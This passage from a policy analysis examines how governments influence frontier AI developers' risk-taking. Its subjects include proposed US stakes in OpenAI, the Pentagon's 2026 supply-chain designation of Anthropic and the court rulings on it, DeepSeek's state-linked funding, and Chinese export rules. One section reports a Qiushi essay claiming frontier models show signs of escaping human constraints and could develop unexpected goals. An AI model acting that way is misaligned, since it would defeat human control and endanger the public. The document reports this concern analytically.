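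Developers cannot be sure that the protection they get from export controls will last. In December 2025, Trump said that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. A company that expects its lead to shrink has less reason to spend time on safety.

### The government as shareholder

The Trump administration had taken shares in other companies before it discussed AI developers. In June 2025 U.S. Steel gave the government a "golden share" to win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets the government veto plant closures and some other business decisions. Two months later the government took about 10% of the chip maker Intel, largely in exchange for grants Intel was already due to receive. In May 2026 it took stakes in nine quantum computing companies, including IBM, as part of a $2 billion grant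 programme.

The talks with AI companies became public on June 5, 2026, through *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) and other news reports. OpenAI had first suggested a government stake more than a year earlier. Asked about the idea, Trump said it "could be a beautiful thing".

On July 2, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's executives had proposed giving the government 5% of the company. In *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*, Deutscher (2026) calculated that the shares would be worth $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Other developers might also give 5%, and a 5% stake in Anthropic would be worth $48.25 billion. The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

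The administration had not announced a stake in any leading AI company by November 1, when Kyrylenko still described Trump as considering the idea.

The proposal would reverse the usual direction of state support. OpenAI would give the government shares worth more than 200 times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract, presumably in the hope of favourable treatment. If the government bought the shares instead, as it did with other companies, OpenAI would have more money to spend on development.

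A gift of shares to the government would not by itself change how much risk the other owners were willing to take. If the government took 5% of a company that stood to gain 10 or lose 20, the other shareholders would stand to gain 9.5 or lose 19, so their risk threshold would still be 33.3%. It would rise only if they expected the government to protect its investment, for example by rescuing the company or relaxing a rule.

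### Owner and regulator

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) noted that a government that owns part of a developer has a conflict of interest when it regulates that developer. The conflict is not entirely new, because the federal government already benefits when companies do well by taking 21% of their taxable profits. But an unprofitable company pays little tax, while the value of a stake can change as soon as a regulator announces a decision.

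The size of the conflict depends on the rule. If a safety test delayed an OpenAI product and shifted 10% of the company's value to its American competitors, the country as a whole would lose nothing, but the government's 5% stake would fall by about $4.3 billion. If the test could prevent an accident that would cost the public $1 trillion, a government without a stake would want the test no matter how unlikely the accident was. A government that weighed its own loss against the public benefit would want it only if it reduced the chance of an accident by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

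If the government also owned 5% of the competitors that gained the business, its losses and gains would cancel out. Equal stakes in all the leading companies, the version Moon attributed to Altman, would give the government less reason to favour one of them. But it would still have a financial reason to oppose a rule that slowed the whole industry. If such a rule reduced the value of OpenAI and Anthropic by 10%, the government would lose about $9 billion on its two stakes.

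A stake could also make the government more careful, but only slightly, because a serious accident might wipe out its investment. If an accident destroyed OpenAI and did $1 trillion of public harm, the government would lose an extra $42.6 billion as a shareholder, which is only about 4% of the harm it should already have been trying to prevent.

Voting rights may matter more than the money. A 5% shareholder can usually be outvoted, but a golden share would let the government block particular decisions. If those included model launches, the government could stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model. The veto at U.S. Steel instead keeps plants open, and a similar veto at an AI company could prevent it from withdrawing a system it had come to consider unsafe. Deutscher reported that it was unclear whether officials would ask AI companies for a golden share.

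### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them with technology or see how the military used its model.

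In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new military platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences, and that AI enabled new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

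Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to serve national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

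The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is indispensable. A designation would penalize refusal but leave the decision with the company. Under the Defense Production Act, the government would make the decision itself, regardless of the company's own risk threshold.

On February 26 Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to replace it. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Neowin's *Anthropic is now officially labelled a "supply chain risk" in the US* describes an angry public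 reaction and a campaign to quit ChatGPT.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers whose products might be used for sabotage or spying. The Pentagon notified Anthropic on March 4. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against the company, emailed Amodei about a revised contract and wrote, "we are very close here".

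### What the designation cost

The Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other federal agencies cut off access to Claude within about a week. One of Anthropic's business partners switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns about the risks of doing business with it.

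Some large contractors were less concerned. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one AI supplier, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. But the designation required Anthropic to stop its military work with the software company Palantir, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*.

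PBS judged that Anthropic could afford to lose its Pentagon contract, but that Hegseth's ultimatum posed broader risks. Anthropic told the California court that, if the full restrictions remained in place, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients. It estimated its total loss for 2026 at "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be 20 times the most the contract could bring in during a year. The estimate may be high, because Anthropic was trying to persuade a judge that it was suffering serious harm. The estimate also assumed the widest version of the ban, which never took full effect.

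Anthropic sued in two courts because the two laws had separate routes for appeals. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the first law. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the second. It weighed military needs during an active conflict against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon could therefore exclude Anthropic from its contracts, but the company could still work with other agencies.

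By then, some of those agencies wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had announced it on April 7 and offered it to selected organisations for defence against cyberattacks. Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials on April 17, and news reports indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

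The government intervened again on June 12, this time ordering Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning the models off for every customer (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

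The June order made advancing less profitable, because Anthropic lost more than two weeks of sales from models it had already launched. It also showed that the government can stop the use of a frontier model without owning any part of the company. But the order restricted who could use the models and would not have protected anyone from an accident caused by American users. A government worried mainly about its rivals may restrict foreigners' use of a powerful system while encouraging its use at home.

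### The California ruling

On August 27, 2026, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process before imposing the penalties. She also found that Hegseth had broken the law he used to make the first designation. That law, written in 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system, and it does not permit a general ban on dealing with a company. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

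The evidence for the designation was weak. Michael's four-page memo, the only detailed justification, came after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. The government's remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic.

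Government lawyers said that the Pentagon would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused in private. Lin did not believe them. The two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which the government had praised Claude and given Anthropic a high security clearance. Officials had raised the possibility of a supply-chain designation only after the disagreement became public.

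Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that companies may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to try to stop contractors from buying Claude for work unrelated to the military.

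### The appeals ruling

On September 25, the appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. That designation rested on a 2018 law that covers anyone who might "sabotage" a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the law was meant for hostile states and others with bad intentions. The majority held that the law concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and read "manipulate" to mean operating or controlling something skilfully, whatever the motive.

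Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to deal with deliberate sabotage carried out by deception. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a supplier becomes a supply-chain risk as soon as it can and will enforce a contract term that the Pentagon considers too restrictive. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, agreed with her in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Its criticism is therefore not neutral, but Henderson's concern follows directly from the majority's definition.

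The two courts disagreed partly because they were interpreting different laws. They also differed on the Constitution. Lin found that the government had violated it, while the appeals court found that Hegseth had acted within its limits and that he was due more deference on national security.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, it argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. The court had still not decided whether to rehear the case on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

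### The price of refusing

A penalty for holding back can affect a company's decision more than a reward of the same size for succeeding, because the company avoids the penalty by going ahead but collects the reward only if its system works. The company in the earlier example would gain 10 from success and could lose 20. If the government offers it another 5 for succeeding, its risk threshold rises from 33% to 43%. If the government instead fines it 5 for holding back, the threshold rises to 50%.

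This example fits the Anthropic dispute only loosely, because the Pentagon was demanding more freedom to use an existing model, not the launch of a new one. But a government could use the same powers against a company that delayed a model the military wanted. If the appeals ruling stands, this will be easier, because the Pentagon will not have to show that the company meant harm.

Several trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. OpenAI quickly reached an agreement with the Pentagon, perhaps because of the threat, though it may have wanted the business anyway. The agreement apparently included OpenAI's own "safety layer," which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff.

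Developers may draw different lessons depending on which court they believe. If Lin is right, the government punished Anthropic mainly for criticising it in public, and a company that refuses quietly may lose no more than a contract. Quiet refusal would then be less risky for developers but leave the public less informed. In the case before Lin, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage experts from openly discussing "catastrophic misuse" of AI. The unilateralist's curse is harder to correct when developers withhold evidence of danger. If the government's account is right, Anthropic would have been penalised for refusing even if it had stayed quiet.

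The harm from refusing the government also depends on the company. Anthropic sold most of its services to private customers, and its valuation had reached about $965 billion by July 2026, four months after the designation. A smaller developer that relied on defence work might have had to give in. Agreeing may hurt a developer too, since some users left OpenAI in protest.

Anthropic's bargaining position seems to have improved once it had a model that the government badly wanted. White House officials were discussing collaboration within two months of Trump's promise that the government would never do business with the company again. Other developers could reasonably conclude that a more capable system is the best protection against political pressure, which would give them another reason to build one.

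## State support in China and other countries

By November 2026, China's government owned part of a frontier developer, while the Trump administration had only discussed owning part of one. State-owned investors held roughly 5% of DeepSeek, China's best-known developer, after a funding round that autumn, about the same share OpenAI had offered the US government. But DeepSeek's founder kept control of the company, and most of its money came from private investors. The Chinese government influences developers mainly through other powers, such as deciding who may invest in them and what they may sell abroad.

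### Who pays for Chinese AI

DeepSeek took no outside money before 2026. Its funding had all come from High-Flyer, a hedge fund also founded by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*). In May 2026, *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026) reported that the lead investor in DeepSeek's first round was the Big Fund, which finances China's chipmakers for the state. In the final figures, however, Liang himself contributed the most, about 20 billion yuan out of roughly 50 billion, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

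State investors supplied only 2% of DeepSeek's first financing round, according to Zhidongxi's *Details of Liang Wenfeng's 100-Billion-Yuan Financing Revealed* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. Nearly all of the state money came from the national AI industry fund, which invested 1 billion yuan. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek's First Financing Round Lands* (2026) reported that this bought about 0.28% of the company.

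The state's share was much larger in the second round, a few months later. *DeepSeek's 100-Billion-Yuan Financing Lands* (Liu, 2026) put the total at about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion), with 27% from state-owned investors, including the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the broker CITIC Securities. The national AI fund added another 1 billion yuan. Over the two rounds, state investors supplied about 19% of the money and technology companies about 42%.

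The investors valued DeepSeek at about 615.5 billion yuan, so 27% of the second round bought roughly 4.6% of the company. The fund's earlier stake brings the state's total to just under 5%. This is an estimate, because DeepSeek has not published the terms.

These shares come with little power. In the first round, nearly all outside investors had to join a partnership that Liang manages, with no voting rights and a five-year ban on selling, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Only the national AI fund bought its shares directly and kept its voting rights. It probably did so again in the second round, because Tencent's 10 billion yuan made up 9.57% of that round's partnership, which implies a partnership of about 104.5 billion yuan, 1 billion less than the round's reported total.

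IT Home's *DeepSeek Completes New Financing, Liang Wenfeng Keeps Absolute Control* (2026) calculated that Liang still holds about 67% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly. He also set the terms of the financing. *DeepSeek Completes 100-Billion-Yuan Financing* (Yang, 2026) reported that investors who asked for concessions were generally told there was no room to negotiate. At least one state investor stayed out because its rules barred it from investing through the deal's structure. If the government tried to direct DeepSeek through its shares alone, Liang could outvote it.

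State money can also be hard to see. A Shenzhen venture fund owns 11.76% of Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that develops the Kimi models. China Times's *All-Star Shareholder Line-up* (2026) reports that 29.37% of that fund's money came from the national social security fund and 22.03% from Shenzhen's guidance fund. A guidance fund is public money that a local government puts into venture funds to attract private investors to industries it favours. Together the two public investors indirectly own about 6% of Moonshot, but a list of its direct shareholders would not show this. DeepSeek's private investors may include similar funds, in which case 19% understates the state's contribution.

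A pension fund presumably wants a good return and has no particular reason to care whether an American company earns less. Moonshot also has plenty of other investors. It raised $3.5 billion in July 2026 after seeking between $1 billion and $2 billion, according to ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation*. (The headline is in Singapore dollars; the valuation was $35 billion in American money.)

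Zhipu and Alibaba depend on the state to different degrees. In March 2025, state-owned investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put at least 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu. The company has since gone public, and its market value was $95 billion by June 2026, according to Jiang. Alibaba is a large private-sector company listed in New York and Hong Kong. In February 2025, it announced that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI over three years, more than twice what DeepSeek raised in its two rounds.

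Local governments also make computing cheaper. Shanghai, for example, announced in July 2025 that it would issue 600 million yuan of vouchers for companies to spend on computing power. The vouchers could matter a great deal to a start-up, but their total value is less than 1% of DeepSeek's second funding round.

Government-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than 10 a year before 2018, according to figures Lazarus cites from the data company PitchBook. But counting deals exaggerates the state's role when the state contributes little of the money, as in DeepSeek's first funding round, where its share is only 2%.

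Chinese industrial policy usually supports whole sectors, and companies compete for about 80% of that support at the local level, according to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. This can reduce profits. In electric vehicles, total profits fell by 33% between 2017 and 2024. If the same happened in AI, the company in the earlier example would gain 6.7 from success instead of 10. With a possible loss of 20, its risk threshold would fall from 33% to 25%.

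However, local support may also keep more developers in business. In the earlier example, increasing the number of independent developers from five to eight would raise the chance of a wrong launch from 41% to 57%. Cities that each want their own AI champion could therefore increase the total risk even if their subsidies don't make any one company bolder.

### What the government can forbid

In late April 2026, China's economic planning agency told the developers Moonshot and StepFun, as well as TikTok's creator, ByteDance, not to take American money without its permission. Lazarus links the order to Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI company. Chinese officials barred Manus's executives from leaving the country while investigating the sale, then blocked it on national security grounds, as Wang (2026) describes in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*. In January 2025,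 the United States had already banned its investors from backing Chinese AI companies.

These restrictions make Chinese money, including state money, more important to developers. They also reduce what a founder can gain, because a foreign buyer might have paid more. If this lowered a company's prize from 10 to 8, its risk threshold would fall from 33% to 29%.

China is moving to control exports in a similar way. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export rules for 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and China promises simpler licensing for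 open-source exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The draft treats open-source releases more leniently than other exports, which suggests that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese AI. A government that cared only about keeping its technology from rivals would probably restrict these releases first, since anyone can copy them. The ministry would still have the power to refuse a licence if its priorities changed.

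Chinese founders who displease the government can lose more than money. Wang mentions that Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view for five years after criticising financial regulators. Some other executives have gone to prison. Founders seem to have learned to leave the largest questions about AI to officials. Wang quotes the technology analyst Afra Wang as saying that companies build the technology and the state then decides its purpose.

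This power could make developers bolder or more careful. In the earlier example, a fine of 5 for holding back raised a company's threshold from 33% to 50%. A fine of 5 for launching regardless of the outcome would lower it to 17%. The effect depends on what officials want to prevent. Chinese law requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", and Wang considers regime security central to Beijing's idea of AI safety. Officials who look mainly for political content could approve a dangerous model that avoids the subject of Tiananmen and block a harmless one for discussing it.

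### How scarce chips affect developers

American export controls make it harder for Chinese developers to get the most advanced chips. DeepSeek doubled the size of its second funding round partly because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive, according to Zhidongxi, and partly to protect itself in case an AI bubble burst. It is also building a large data centre in Inner Mongolia, as Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) reports. The controls may therefore have pushed DeepSeek towards state investors, although it might have needed them anyway to raise so much money.

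Developers have also tried to do more with fewer chips. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou, 2026) notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Customers can run these models on their own computers without paying for a licence, or use them through the developers' services for a fraction of the price of comparable American models.

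Some developers may be getting around the controls. After Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July 2026, a White House official accused the company of training it on restricted Nvidia chips, ChinaTechNews.com reported. Meanwhile, the Chinese state is investing heavily in domestic chips. PitchBook analyst Kaidi Gao told Lazarus that the government knows it cannot really match Nvidia and is investing where it can make progress most easily, including in semiconductors and computing infrastructure.

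### First place or wide use?

Observers disagree about what Beijing wants from its support for AI developers. On one reading, it seeks first place in general AI. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The national AI fund has twice invested in DeepSeek, whose founder told investors that the company wants only to make AI more intelligent, according to Jiang. State media also treat private companies' successes as national ones. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, calls Kimi K3 a member of the "China team".

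None of this is strong evidence of a race to general AI. An "innovation centre" could lead in factory robots or medical software without building the most powerful model. The national fund's two investments total 2 billion yuan, only about 1.3% of what DeepSeek raised. Liang's ambitions are his own, even if state investors are willing to profit from them.

On the other reading, Beijing prioritizes the wide use of AI in industry. The main document supporting this view is the State Council's AI Plus policy of August 2025, which aims for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These targets measure how much China uses AI, so the country could meet them even if the United States stayed ahead. CSIS describes a similar strategy of investing in core industries, offering reliable open-source platforms and building AI into the whole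 economy. The theory is that models designed for particular commercial needs will pay off sooner than frontier models.

Even so, AI Plus also calls for better basic models, and a policy of spreading AI may not succeed. According to Microsoft figures cited by CSIS, only 15.4% of working-age people in China used AI in late 2025, compared with 26.3% in the United States. A McKinsey survey found nearly equal use by businesses in the two regions. China clearly leads in factory robots, with about 2 million in operation in 2024, compared with fewer than 400,000 in the United States.

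The evidence fits the second reading better for the central government and the first better for DeepSeek. But the government could change its mind quickly, and it already owns shares in companies trying to build general AI.

### The Qiushi essay on loss of control

Beijing's aims also depend on how dangerous its leaders think AI is. On November 16, 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an unusually direct warning, *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (Qing Yuan, 2026). Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and warns that they might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Qing Yuan adds that such risks cross borders and no country can manage them alone.

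Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). Qiushi's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so it was probably deliberate.

Qing Yuan describes a shared catastrophe, in the terms of the race models. The essay says AI must always remain under human control and calls for safety limits that nobody may cross. But it does not call for Chinese developers to slow down, and it supports leaving room for innovation. It says export controls by "individual countries", presumably the United States above all, have damaged trust and made it harder to cooperate on military AI and joint risk assessments.

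The essay recommends building trust first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. This may be realistic, but it would do little to stop an uncontrolled AI system in the next few years. The essay could also serve a diplomatic purpose, since it supports China's opposition to American export controls and its push for a larger role for international bodies, including one that China helped set up in Shanghai in 2026.

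Someone who accepts the essay's argument might still decide to advance. If Chinese leaders believe no country can control the risk alone, they may see little point in holding back unless the United States does too.

### What each aim implies for the relative-gains weight

If Beijing mainly wants to be first, its relative-gains weight, k, is well above zero, and it will accept a higher risk of shared catastrophe. China may also resemble the trailing state in Stafford and colleagues' model, which gambles on unsafe technology when it is close behind a very hostile rival. Zhou thinks the gap between China and the United States is narrowing.

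If Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used, it has a good alternative to gambling on the most powerful system. Suppose that using existing AI throughout the economy is worth 6 to China and 2 to the United States, and that China would have to give this up to build a frontier system. Success would be worth 10 to China and 2 to the United States, while in a disaster each country would lose 90. With k at 0, China's threshold falls from the 10% of the earlier example to 4%, because success would add only 4 to what China could have safely. With k at 1, it falls from 16.7% to 7.4%.

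However, China may not have to choose. If it could keep the 6 while also building the frontier system, success would bring 16, and the threshold with k at 0 would be 9.4%. Scarce chips make a choice more likely, since a chip cannot train a new model and serve a factory at the same time. American chip controls could therefore make China more reluctant to gamble on frontier AI if its leaders care mostly about wide use, but if they care mostly about first place, the controls might make them more hostile without changing that aim.

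A policy of promoting wide use of AI can also aim to beat the United States. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, wants the state to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. A country could compete fiercely for customers in this way while accepting little risk of catastrophe, because a cheaper model may win more customers than a more powerful one.

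Publishing model weights is similarly ambiguous. It lets American companies use Chinese models too, which raises the rival's payoff and so suggests a low k. For example, Airbnb relies on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, according to CSIS. But free models also take business from American developers that charge for access, which would please a government with a high k. A commentary at China-US Focus combines both attitudes. It rejects zero-sum thinking but also describes an opportunity for China to break Western technology monopolies.

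Wide use also creates dangers. Qing Yuan writes that criminals used open-source tools to mass-produce false content in 2026, and used AI to attack water and power systems in several cities. Most such harm would be far less severe than a catastrophe that destroyed both countries, but a low k doesn't protect against it.

### Gulf investors in foreign developers

Few other countries have a realistic chance of being first. Some rich Gulf states buy shares in foreign developers instead. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority among the investors in its $13 billion round of September 2025. In January 2025 OpenAI listed MGX, a state-backed investor from Abu Dhabi, as one of the first funders of Stargate, its American data centre project. Four months later OpenAI announced a large data centre in Abu Dhabi.

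A fund with shares in several competing developers has little reason to care which one wins. Its government may want things besides profit, such as chips, data centres and good relations with Washington, but these are all absolute gains. The United Arab Emirates could still compare itself with Saudi Arabia, but that rivalry would be over who hosts more data centres, not who controls the first superintelligence.

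Such a country might accept much less risk than the company it invests in. Suppose a fund owns 2% of a developer that would gain 10 from success. The fund's share is worth 0.2, and its country gains another 2 from using the technology. If the country would lose 90 in a disaster, it would accept at most a 2.4% chance of one, compared with 33% for the developer, which could lose no more than 20. Shareholders with small stakes rarely decide when to launch, so the country's money can help the developer build a system that the country would prefer not to have built.

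### Building at home to avoid dependence

France, Japan and South Korea also want their own AI developers. Bpifrance, a French public investment bank, has invested in Mistral, the country's leading developer. Since 2024, the Japanese economy ministry's GENIAC programme has helped pay for the computing that domestic companies need to train models. In August 2025, South Korea's science ministry chose five teams to build national models with government support, and planned to eliminate some of them in later rounds.

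The European Union combines support with regulation. Zhou describes a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres). Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) that by November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen was planning seven of them for about €30 billion. She thought Europe needed at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty. By comparison, DeepSeek alone raised about $23 billion in roughly five months.

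These sums are too small to make first place likely, but a country can value its own AI without expecting to be first. A government that had relied on Anthropic's newest models for its hospitals or tax office would have been in trouble during the June 2026 shutdown, even if it had friendly relations with the United States.

A country can value independence from foreign AI suppliers the way it would value insurance. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a foreign supplier cuts off access, and the country would then lose 30. If a domestic model would reduce that loss to 10, it saves 2 on average, so the country should be willing to pay up to 2 for it. The model only has to be good enough to keep essential services running, so a country that wants this insurance has little reason to launch an untested system at the frontier.

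Under Grieco's formula, such a country has a relative payoff only if it compares itself with a rival, which for South Korea could be Japan as easily as the United States. Snidal's argument implies that relative gains should matter less when there are several possible rivals. But Powell's explanation still applies, because a supplier can use its lead to put pressure on a dependent country. If each unit of the supplier's lead adds 1 percentage point to the chance of pressure that would lower the country's payoff by 20 units, the country behaves as if k were 0.2. If a domestic alternative halves that loss, k falls to 0.1.

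A country that wants to avoid dependence therefore has a weak, mostly defensive concern for relative gains. This resembles the concern about falling behind that Grieco attributed to states, but the country can avoid dependence without overtaking anyone.

But full independence is difficult. Zhou notes that Europe imports 60% of its AI chips from Nvidia, so a French model may still depend on American hardware. Electricity can also be an obstacle. In April 2026 OpenAI suspended a large project in north-east England, where industrial power cost about four times as much as in the United States and a grid connection could take three to eight years.

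Some European organisations use Chinese open-weight models to depend less on a single American supplier. No foreign company can switch off a model that runs on a customer's own computers, but the customer still relies on China for the next version, which China's export rules could one day restrict.

National programmes can also create unintended races between domestic companies. South Korea may want only a dependable national model, but each of its five teams risks losing government support if it falls behind another. Being second or third in the country could matter more to these companies than being behind OpenAI. Judging the teams partly on safety would reduce the temptation to cut corners.

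### Who decides to advance

In both China and the United States, AI companies usually decide what to build and when to launch it. At DeepSeek, Liang makes these decisions, and his control is more secure than that of most chief executives. American developers can challenge their government in court, as Anthropic did. Chinese founders have much less chance of resisting an order, so a Chinese ministry could stop a launch more easily than an American agency could.

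Investment funds have less power than their size suggests. China's national AI fund has votes at DeepSeek but owns only a fraction of 1%, and Gulf funds rely on foreign managers' judgement. Ministries in Japan and South Korea exert influence earlier, by choosing which companies get subsidised computing, but the companies still design the models. The European Union gives its regulators powers over the riskiest models, including foreign models sold in Europe.

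A ministry's veto could greatly reduce the chance of a dangerous launch. Suppose a ministry must approve every launch by the five independent developers in the earlier example. If the ministry wrongly approves 30% of dangerous systems, and its mistakes are independent of the developers' and of each other, each developer's chance of a wrong launch falls from 10% to 3%. The chance that at least one developer launches a dangerous system falls from 41% to 14%. If the ministry checks only for political content and misses every other danger, the chance stays at 41%.

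The veto also has to come early enough. Anthropic could obey Washington's order in June 2026 because its models ran on computers it controlled. Chinese developers that publish their weights cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so even a government with Beijing's powers has to find the danger before release.

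## Do developers and governments act on the race argument?

Technology executives and officials often argue that the United States must not slow its AI developers, because China would then overtake them. If they believe this, it should affect what they do even when it conflicts with their other interests. But much of what companies request on these grounds, such as fewer rules and more government contracts, would also make them richer, so their words alone are weak evidence of their motives.

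A better test is how a company behaves when its rival is domestic. Suppose OpenAI is about to overtake Anthropic and no Chinese developer is close to either. The United States will lead whichever company wins, so Anthropic has a commercial reason to hurry but no reason based on competition with China. If it cuts its safety testing, China is probably not the reason. Anthropic might also cut testing because it believes that it is the more careful company and that everyone would be safer with it in front. This would be the "saviour premium" from Tan's race model, applied within one country.

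### How the argument spread

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its plan to lead in AI by 2030. According to a later New Yorker report, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

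Mark Zuckerberg used the argument in 2018, when senators questioned him about Facebook's handling of personal data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. His prepared notes also included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government. He may have changed his mind about China, but he made the argument when Congress was considering rules for his company. Rendall and colleagues quote him in August 2026 still calling for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

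Defence suppliers used the argument to ask for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale AI, whose chief executive warned Congress about Chinese spending, won a $249 million contract in 2022. The Pentagon might have bought these products anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that the warnings worked.

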